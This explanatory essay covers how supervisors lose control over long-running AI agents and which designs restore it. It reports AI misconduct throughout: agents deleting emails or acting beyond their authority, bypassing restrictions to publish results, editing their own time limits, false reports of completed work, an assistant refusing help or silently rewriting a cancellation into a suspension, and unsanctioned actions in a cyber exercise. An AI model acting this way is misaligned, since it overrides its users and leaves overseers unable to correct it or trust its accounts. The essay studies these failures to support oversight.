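Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still followed a user's instruction after its context was compacted into a summary. The agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested messages to delete, and the user told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent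 deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary had lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used leading commercial models on much longer tasks. In one task, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no deriving the new program from the old one or merely wrapping it. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two by the tenth. Each summary is based on the one before, so later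 summaries don't restore a lost rule. Part of the increase could also come from the mix of models, if those that lose the most rules also compact most often.

These agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

For rational control, the most telling result comes from 44 real coding sessions in which people had given an agent 269 instructions before compaction. The summaries kept about 81% of them, but some kinds of instruction survived much better than others:

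| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary | An equivalent on the storage job |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | Cut the bill by 20% |
| How to work | 35.9% | Show me each list before you delete anything |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% | Don't touch finance's folders |

The agent usually keeps the goal but is more likely to lose the limits on how to pursue it. Salle and colleagues suggest this happens because a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the limits to continue. It can also recover facts about the product from its own files, whereas an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. The supervisor would still see steady progress towards the 20% target.

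Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models, and they inserted the constraints into long records, many of them stitched together from separate conversations. The 81% figure is probably a better guide to the leading coding agents, but it depends on a language model's judgement of what each summary kept. With a second model as judge, the loss was 24.5% rather than 19%. Salle and colleagues also didn't measure how often agents in the real sessions broke an instruction because a summary had left it out.

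### Finished steps that make it costly to change course

By the time a supervisor notices an agent's choice that she dislikes, reversing it may cost more than keeping it. Suppose that on the twelfth day of the job she learns that the agent has moved most of the photo archive to slower storage, just before the designers need it for a campaign. She would have preferred another way to save the money, which she thinks would have been worth $500 more to the company. But the provider charges $1,500 to bring the files back early. Switching on the first day would have been free and gained the company $500, but switching now would leave it $1,000 worse off, so she sensibly lets the agent continue with a plan she would have rejected.

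The agent's early choice has changed which option is best for her. This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist because of what they have already spent, since she would still have to spend the $1,500.

Correcting coding agents already creates extra work on a small scale. A developer told Dhanorkar and Passi that an agent doesn't get back on track when he redirects it, so he stops it, rewrites his prompt and starts again. Another reviews all the code again after each correction, because the agent may have changed other parts as well. This is practical because the interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. On a job that runs for a month, starting again could mean losing weeks of work, though neither study measured how the extra work grows with the length of a task.

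Unfinished work creates a similar problem. Passi and Singh note that when an agent completes only 80% of a task, someone has to find out whether the remaining 20% is routine cleanup or a sign that the agent's assumptions were wrong. To do that, they may have to inspect the 80% they thought was finished.

### Judging the work by the agent's account of it

The full record of a job is usually too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A supervisor who reads 240 words a minute would spend about half an hour reading them to check the answer.

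Supervisors therefore rely on shorter accounts that the agent writes. Several developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One said he looks at the plan and the final result and doesn't care what happens in between. Another checked an agent's work against its closing summary and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". A supervisor who does this is only testing whether the agent's account is consistent with itself. A storage agent could truthfully report that it had "optimised redundancy" and lowered the bill without telling the supervisor which copies it had deleted.

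Compaction makes such accounts less useful for finding broken rules. If the model's working context no longer contains the instruction to leave finance's folders alone, the agent has no reason to report that it deleted one. The supervisor could catch the omission by comparing the summary with her original instruction and the list of deleted files, but she would then be relying on those records rather than on the agent's account.

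*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that training could make agents' explanations worse. Developers often use people's approvals as evidence that an agent performed well. Tired supervisors approve explanations that are fluent and easy to skim, so training on their approvals could lead agents to write more explanations of that kind. The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop and reports no experiment demonstrating it. The loop would be weaker if developers checked approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

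### What the supervisor stops knowing

The supervisor's knowledge may also decline over months of relying on an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who delegate a task get less practice at gathering evidence, considering alternatives and recognising mistakes, the abilities they need to supervise it. Newcomers may never acquire these abilities.

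Suppose the head of IT used to clean up the storage with her staff every spring. She knew that the designers complained when photographs loaded slowly, and that somebody had once put tax records in a folder called "VAT log". She then leaves the job to an agent for two years. In that time, the designers change their software, the company adds thousands of folders, and the colleague who knew about the VAT log leaves. She can still ask for a 20% saving, but she no longer knows whether that is easy to find or would mean losing something valuable. She is therefore less able both to set the goal and to judge the plan.

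There is more evidence for the short-term version of this problem than for the long-term one. A developer in Dhanorkar and Passi's study wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, to code that an agent had written, but it took him quite a while because he first had to work out how the code was organised. Another released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that he was no judge of the language. Both developers lacked knowledge they would have gained by doing the work themselves, rather than knowledge they had once had and lost.

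Mitchell and colleagues base their case for long-term skill loss on research into other kinds of automation and early studies of generative AI. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost a skill. None of this research followed supervisors of AI agents for years to see whether they became worse at judging plans. The loss is plausible, especially since Bainbridge described it in operators of older machines, but nobody knows how large it is or how fast it happens.

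People might also adapt, as they learned to use search engines with some care. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise while she keeps track of a plan already under way. That makes adapting harder, but not necessarily impossible.

### How small differences add up

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to depart from what its supervisor would have chosen. Suppose that each time the agent makes a choice she would care about, it has a 0.98 probability of choosing as she would have, independently of its other choices. The probability that all its choices match hers is then 0.98 raised to the power of the number of choices, so it falls as the number of choices grows.

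| Number of choices | Runs in which every choice matches | Average number of mismatches per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 45% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |

Real choices aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands which records the law protects will probably misjudge every folder of tax records in the same way, so the mismatches will be concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, a single reading of the goal determines all 40 choices. If the agent gets that reading right 98% of the time, all 40 choices match in 98% of runs and all 40 are wrong in the other 2%. The average is still 0.8 mismatches per run. For a given average, the table therefore overstates how many runs contain a mismatch and understates how many mismatches those runs contain.

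Passi and Singh describe an error that would spread in this way. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one. An agent that ignores this when moving data between them can shift every label in an analysis by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

The table could also be too optimistic. If the 98% came from short tasks, it might not hold later in a long one, when the context is fuller and some instructions have been lost. If the probability of a match were 0.98 for each of the first 20 choices and 0.95 for each of the next 20, all 40 would match in only 24% of runs. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real supervisors, and real supervisors wouldn't care equally about every mismatch.

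Agents can now complete tasks long enough to contain many such choices. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a supervisor spends 20 minutes reviewing an agent's work, her review takes about 9% of the time a person would have needed for a 214-minute task, but about 2% for a 16-hour task.

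METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The horizon is how long a task takes human experts when the model has a 50% chance of completing it, and the agent may work for much less time than that. Completing a task also doesn't show that the agent made the choices a supervisor would have made. Judging by the short turns in Claude Code, most people still delegate much less at a time than METR's figures indicate they could.

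### Don't managers have the same freedom?

A company owner may give a manager a target and let her choose the means, change the plan and report in summaries. Few people would say that the owner has lost control of the manager's aims. If this freedom is harmless in a manager, worrying about it in an AI agent may seem odd.

The comparison shows that leaving choices open isn't in itself a loss of rational control. An owner who doesn't care how the manager saves money loses nothing when the manager decides. Even when the owner does care, a good manager has usually learned what the company values, so she can rank the backups above the photographs without asking, or recognise that she ought to ask. Open subgoals and competing aims are therefore dangerous mainly when the agent lacks this knowledge and doesn't consult anyone.

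Other mechanisms weaken control over an agent more than control over a human manager. A manager may forget an instruction, but she is unlikely to lose a third of her standing orders in an afternoon and continue as if nothing had happened, as an agent might. If she abandons an approved plan, she usually understands which changes the owner would want to hear about. The owner also hears from accountants, customers and other staff, so the owner needn't rely on the manager's report. An agent's supervisor may have only the agent's summary and a log she has no time to read.

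The steps a manager has already finished also limit the owner's options, but a manager might take weeks to make changes that an agent makes in a day, so the owner has more time to object. Owners lose touch with the details of the work too, but they can usually ask someone who still does it. A company that has given the whole job to an agent may have nobody left to ask.

Delegation between people also often fails, which is why economists developed principal-agent theory. The comparison with managers supports delegating to AI agents only to the extent that a company gives its supervisors similar ways to find out what is going on.

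### Could freedom from detail improve judgement?

A supervisor who doesn't have to approve 2,000 deletions has time to consider whether the company should cut its storage bill, save money elsewhere, or pay more to keep its photographs easy to access. On this view, an agent that handles the details strengthens rational control because it lets the supervisor concentrate on goals.

This is partly right. Approving every action gave the storage supervisor little sense of the overall direction, and Claude Code users reject a much larger share of plans than of single requests. The developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents, and one insisted on settling the requirements and design before the agent wrote any code. Leaving minor subgoals to the agent can therefore improve a supervisor's control over the major ones.

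But people also learn what they want by finding out what they would have to give up for it. The supervisor may want a 20% saving until she learns that it would mean losing the company's third backup copy, and then decide that 12% is enough. If the agent makes the trade without telling her, she has more time to think about the goal but lacks the fact that would have changed her mind. She needs the details that bear on whether the goal is worth pursuing, and she may not recognise them if she no longer knows the job.

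Having time to think about ends also doesn't restore a supervisor's instruction once it has dropped out of the agent's context. If the agent later replaces its plan, the supervisor has thought carefully about a plan that the agent is no longer following.

### Will better agents make the problem disappear?

More capable agents may be better at working out what their supervisors want. They might guess that a company would rather wait for photographs than risk losing files, or ask when they can't tell. Models already differ widely in how well they preserve instructions. In the program-rebuilding task, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues think that newer models may write better summaries, but they can't separate this from the effects of training with a longer context window.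 Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of constraints without changing the model, by using separate software to store them outside the summary.

The loss of instructions is therefore probably the easiest of these mechanisms to fix. Misread goals and unhelpful summaries may also become less common, but the benefit will be smaller if people respond by delegating longer jobs. An agent that matched its supervisor's choice with probability 0.998 would be one-tenth as likely as the earlier agent to differ from her on any one choice. It would match her on all 40 choices in 92% of runs. Over 400 choices, it would match her on every one in only 45% of runs, the same as the earlier agent over 40.

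Mitchell and colleagues reply to the stronger claim that alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) will remove the need for oversight. They argue that this claim relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Their argument justifies keeping supervisors for now, but it doesn't rule out agents that need much less supervision later.

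Some of the mechanisms don't depend on the agent's mistakes. A very capable agent may leave its supervisor with even less practice, so she would know less about the job if she had to take over. It also can't make the provider refund the cost of reversing a step. And if the supervisor has never considered whether backups matter more than quick access to photographs, she has no settled preference for the agent to infer. The agent might correctly predict what she would say if asked, but thinking about the question might also have led her to change the target, and she can do that only if the agent asks her before it acts.

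## How do today's agents depart from what their supervisors wanted?

One complaint about AI agents is that they act without asking. A programmer on Reddit wrote that Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, went ahead where a human colleague would have paused to ask a question. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out the posts that described a specific failure. A failure meant that the agent carried out the work in a way the user didn't expect or want, even if it finished the task. Complaints that an agent wasn't good enough at something did not count.

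The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against two researchers' labels for 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it flagged were genuine, but it missed about a third of those the researchers found. Mittal and colleagues divide the failures into 23 categories, which form seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
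| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| False reports | 17.3% | The agent reports updating a file that it left unchanged |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | The agent edits files outside the task |
| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | The agent presents a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent gives out customers' names |
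| Gaming the task | 1.9% | The agent marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm it |

These shares don't show which failures users meet most often, since people tend to post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Their answers had almost no correlation with the Reddit shares (0.03). For example, 13 of 16 people said an agent had answered their criticism with flattery or excessive apology, which made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. The survey's figures are also rough, because only 14 to 17 people answered for each category.

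Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, the survey probably undercounts those failures, because people can't report what they didn't notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who hadn't did. Experience may have taught them what to look for, or some of the others may have had the same failure without realising it.

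### Which kind of control was missing?

Mittal and colleagues did not classify failures by kind of control, but their definitions allow a rough sorting:

| What the user lacked | Categories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | None | 0% |
| Situational control | Not adapting when circumstances change; exposing information to the wrong people | 3.0% |
| Rational control | Making a plan nobody asked for; departing from the agreed plan; adding work outside the task; passing a check without doing what it was for | 22.7% |
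| Any of the three, depending on the case | Breaking an explicit instruction; running on without progress; wasting resources; stopping too early | 42.0% |
| Accurate information | False reports about actions, files, tools or sources; overconfidence; overrating its own work | 21.4% |
| A say in what the agent may do | Acting without asking; asking needlessly; bypassing safeguards; exceeding its role; handing too much to other agents | 8.1% |
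| None of these | Flattery; agreeing too readily | 2.7% |

The study counted no motor control failures because its definition of failure left out most plain mistakes. Agents do issue faulty commands. In one of the survey's scenarios, which a language model wrote from users' reports, an agent creates a document that turns out to be empty.

Situational failures may be rare in these posts because about three-quarters of the posts reporting a failure came from programming forums, and programmers can usually test a change before anyone depends on it. An agent that sends messages or deletes shared files has more opportunities to act at the wrong moment.

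Only about a quarter of the reported failures belong clearly to one kind of control, because the categories describe what an agent did, while Pacherie's division depends on what someone should have checked the action against. On the storage job, for example, an agent that broke an explicit instruction might have been told to delete only files that end in "log" (motor), to wait until finance had finished (situational), or to keep the tax records (rational). An agent that keeps running without making progress might be repeating a command that doesn't work, waiting for a file that nobody will send, or pursuing a saving too small to be worth the cost. Sorting such failures requires knowing the instruction and the circumstances, so Pacherie's division is better suited to examining a particular job than to counting complaints.

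False reports are a bigger problem. If the storage agent reports that it has moved the photo archive when it hasn't, the supervisor can't tell whether the command worked, whether the designers are about to lose access to their photographs, or whether the plan is on course. She has lost the feedback she needs for all three kinds of control. A supervisor could fill in the feedback part of the control specification with "a progress note every ten minutes" without considering whether the notes are true. She should also record who writes each piece of feedback and whether she can check it against something the agent didn't write.

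### Correct actions that nobody approved

People sometimes object to what an agent did even though it made no obvious mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, write files and send messages. The tasks were to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

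The students trusted the agent least on the email task, where their average trust was 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks. They also most wanted it to ask before acting on that task, with an average of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, although the task was to draft the email and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out.

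Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when people regret an agent's action because they would not have authorised it, even if the agent did it well. The email is hard to sort by kind of control, because the command worked, nothing suggests that the moment was wrong, and sending the email was the goal. But control also covers what a person could have corrected if something had been wrong. The agent sent the email, which could not be undone, before the students could check the draft against what they knew about the professor and the project. They therefore lacked some situational control, whether or not the email needed changing.

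They also felt that the agent had exceeded its authority. A supervisor who tells an agent to send an email has authorised it to send one, but hasn't approved the text, which nobody has written yet. The control specification doesn't make this distinction. It needs a sixth question about which actions require the supervisor's permission even when they are correct. For example, the head of IT might ask the agent to delete old files but still want to approve every permanent deletion.

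The study doesn't fully separate regret about permission from disappointment with the result. The students rated the agent's success at 3.70 on the email task and at least 4.30 on every other task, so some of their distrust may have come from the quality of the email. The researchers also asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task. That question invites criticism, but it doesn't explain why all the students made the same criticism. All of them did the tasks in the same order, with an agent that sends emails without showing them to the user first.

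Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. Trust stayed at 3.80 in the assignment task, which had the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before using it. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways.

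### When the supervisor changes direction

People also need to be able to change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that, without permission, let what they have inferred about a user from earlier exchanges override the user's current instruction. Yang collected 118 public reports of how assistants handled history and changes of direction. In one report, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the "final" attempts the user had already made that day, described the requests as procrastination and refused to help.

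Keeping to an earlier direction isn't always a failure, because the user may have authorised the assistant to hold to it. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

To test how models handle a reversal, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the removal of an employee called Alex. The executive defended the decision, wavered, or came to regret it, depending on the run. The executive then asked for a document that went against the direction of the conversation, either an offer to take Alex back or an announcement that the company would recruit someone from outside.

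| Model | Runs in which it wrote the document |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 |

When Yang gave five of these models the same requests without the conversation, they wrote the document all 130 times, so the conversation accounted for the difference. Of the 197 documents the models wrote, however, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

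After an open refusal, the supervisor at least knows that her instruction hasn't taken effect. She may not notice an altered document, as Yang found in an experiment with 360 people. The participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, they told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. The researchers had scripted the assistant's responses. For one group it wrote the cancellation, and for another it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

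| What the assistant wrote | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Suspension | 7 | 45 | 8 |

In the groups where the assistant openly resisted, 47% to 60% of people sent a letter, and every letter was a cancellation. Resistance delayed or discouraged people, but it didn't make them carry out a different decision.

The suspension letter is a clear failure of rational control because it served a different aim from the one in the instruction, even if it was perfectly written and arrived at the right time. People who received it rated their assistant as no more likely to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. They had the full text in front of them, so missing feedback doesn't explain this. They either overlooked the change or accepted it.

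In Yang's experiment, 53 of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed sent the cancellation letter, compared with 7 people in the group whose assistant interfered. Because Yang assigned people to the groups at random, this difference is much stronger evidence than another result Yang points out, that 11 of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People's later answers are a poor guide to what they wanted when they pressed "send". In the group whose assistant obeyed, 26 of the 60 people later preferred suspension, so at least 19 of them (53 + 26 − 60) must have sent a letter that contradicted their later answer, without any interference from the assistant.

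The storage supervisor could face the same problem if she tells the agent for two weeks that savings come first, then decides to stop all deletions and accept a higher bill. If the agent's new plan only postpones the deletions until next month, she may approve it because she expects it to match what she asked for.

### What developers and testers have reported

Developers and public institutes have described more serious departures, mostly in tests or internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model, the goal of a public competition. It had been told to post the result only on the company's Slack. Instead, it followed the competition's written rules and posted the result on GitHub, getting around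 restrictions meant to keep it from outside systems. OpenAI soon closed the public submission, but other competitors had already seen the idea and used it.

The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that didn't come from its supervisor. This was mainly a failure of rational control, because publishing served the competition's aim but broke a limit the supervisor had set. It was also partly a failure of authority, because the model bypassed a safeguard.

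OpenAI also found sequences in which each action could look acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome. It paused internal use of the model, then added monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the rest to be low-severity. One of these is a good example of a motor failure. When some searches got stuck, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it was assessing its own system and published no counts.

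The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said in its *Incident Report* that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. Some of the actions were directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though in the most serious case a human reviewer stopped the agent.

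AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of the test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. AISI hadn't expressly forbidden the agents to deceive outsiders, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to. This was a failure of rational control, because the agents pursued their goal at the expense of a commitment that the supervisors took for granted.

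In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". These two behaviors are especially bad together, because a supervisor often relies on the agent's account to find out that it has exceeded its permission.

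Some of these reports also show how long it takes people to step in. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' actions had begun up to three days earlier. In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent can do irreversible harm before people notice a problem or in the time they then take to stop it.

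### How common is this in ordinary use?

We can't calculate a failure rate from the Reddit posts, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters gave to agents without anything going wrong. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 comes from a difficult exercise with the safeguards off, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Yang designed the conversations about Alex to produce a conflict, so they don't show how often one arises.

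It is also unclear whether longer tasks cause more departures. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which fits the evidence that agents lose instructions when they summarise their work. On Reddit, the share of reports about stopping and use of resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people have begun to delegate larger tasks, but users may also have become more concerned about cost. None of these studies gave the same agent short and long versions of the same job, which researchers would have to do to isolate the effect of length.

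None of them compared agents with people, either. Human assistants also overspend, misreport their work and do things nobody asked for. A person who had spent hours helping an executive defend Alex's removal might well ask what had changed before writing to offer Alex the job back. Similarly, in 38 of the 41 runs in which Claude didn't write the document, it asked for an explanation or suggested reconsidering. It refused outright in the other three. The programmer who thought a human colleague would have paused to ask may be right, but to test this, researchers would have to give people and agents the same vague instructions and the same power to act.

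### Do newer models keep to their supervisors' intentions better?

There is some evidence that agents are getting better at following instructions. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% of the Reddit reports to 20.7% over 18 months. But this is a share of complaints, not a failure rate. If users reported 31 such failures a month throughout, while other reports rose from 69 to 119, the share would fall from 31% to 21% even if agents hadn't improved. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where training a long-running model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer.

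Other results suggest the opposite. AISI tested several OpenAI models in a simulation where an agent could attack targets outside its task. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 completed such an attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the models may have recognised the simulation. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried on even when its instructions prohibited everything they didn't list, and sometimes after reasoning that the action was outside its scope, so a supervisor can't fix the problem by writing a clearer instruction.

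One reason may be that developers are also training models not to give up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Jain said the two were difficult to balance. On the storage job, an older agent might stop when the provider rejects a deletion and report that it can't reach the 20% target. A more persistent agent might find another way to reach it, which is useful if the rejection was a technical fault but harmful if the files were tax records.

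## Which designs give supervisors back control, and of which kind?

The most reliable way to contain a persistent agent is a limit that the agent can't change. If the storage agent has no permission to delete anything in the tax folder, it can't destroy the records there, however many ways it tries to get around a rejected deletion, unless the software that checks permissions has a flaw. Other designs give the supervisor more time to react, better information or more say in the plan. Which of these she needs depends on the kind of control she lacks.

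### Limits the agent can't change

Permission limits rule out certain commands before the agent acts, so the supervisor doesn't have to notice anything. This gives her some motor control. The limits also give her some rational control if they protect one of the company's commitments, such as keeping tax records.

A limit on an agent may not hold if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The developers capped how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to raise the cap instead of making the experiments faster.

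Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. At Microsoft, they built a planning mode for an agent that works in Excel. At first they gave one agent instructions for both planning and carrying out the plan, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was only supposed to plan. They solved this by using two agents and giving the planning agent no editing tools.

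Permission limits require almost no attention from the supervisor during the run, but someone has to foresee the problem. They also block some useful actions. An agent that can't delete anything in the tax folder can't remove duplicates from it either, so someone has to do that by hand.

Fixed permissions don't adapt to circumstances, so they give supervisors little situational control. But the company could have finance's copying program lock a folder while reading from it. This would protect the audit even if the supervisor didn't know it had begun.

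### More time to correct a mistake

A stop button places no burden on supervisors until they need it, but it restores little more than motor control. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

An undo function gives her longer to notice a mistake, but it costs money on the storage job because recoverable files still take up space. The old server logs cost $800 a month to store. If the provider charges for deleted files until it erases them permanently, a thirty-day recovery period would add a one-time cost of about $800.

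Undo can't reverse everything that follows from a mistake. A supervisor can't take back an email once the customer has read it. If the auditors need a file on Tuesday and the supervisor restores it on Thursday, the audit has still been delayed.

A supervisor can more easily stop an agent at a sensible place if she chooses the place beforehand. Kumar and colleagues' prototype had a button that ran the plan only up to a chosen step, and 6 of their 24 participants used it. With such a button, the storage supervisor could let the agent finish with the server logs and check the result before letting it start on the backups. She would avoid interrupting it halfway through moving a database and could still change the rest of the plan.

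### Previews of the next action

A supervisor can also intervene earlier if she knows what the agent is about to do. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments that tested this with people supervising aircraft. Messages telling them what the automated system would do next improved both their performance and their acceptance of the system. The improvement in performance is better evidence of control, because people may accept a system more readily even if its next action is a bad one.

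A preview restores situational control only if it appears early enough and includes the relevant circumstances. If the storage supervisor takes a minute to notice a problem and a stop takes eight seconds, she needs at least 68 seconds' warning. The preview "Deleting the 2022 log folder" describes only the command, but adding "which finance opened four minutes ago" would also give her a relevant circumstance.

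The warning also slows the agent down. If the agent waited 70 seconds before each of 2,000 deletions, the delays would total nearly 39 hours. The company would do better to keep such delays for actions it can't reverse.

### Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

Plan review is the most direct way to restore rational control. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface where users can edit the agent's proposed plan directly or by sending a message, and the agent starts only when they accept it. The prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also lets people comment on a particular part of a plan or change its overall structure.

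*Magentic-UI* presents editing and approving the agent's plan as a way to move the user's effort to the start, so that she has less to correct later and can watch the agent less closely. A supervisor who does watch less closely may gain rational control but lose situational control, because she could miss a change in circumstances after approving the plan. The plan on her screen also differs from the agent's internal version, so the software has to translate her edits correctly.

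*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested when people's involvement improves the result. The study gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither. Those who checked actions could approve each one, comment on it or replace it with their own.

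The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result in three of the tasks and on average:

| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency transactions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set a weekday alarm with one exception | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

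In the currency task, the agent's plan put both transactions into one step. The software could turn each step into only one action, so the agent left out a transaction. People could fix this by splitting the step before the agent started, but those who only checked its actions couldn't, because nobody could change the plan after that point.

The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who checked its actions could correct this. The alarm plan was also correct, but some people made it worse by editing it.

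A person therefore must be able to intervene at the stage where the mistake occurs. Involvement at other stages adds work and sometimes new mistakes, which may be why it made so little difference to the averages.

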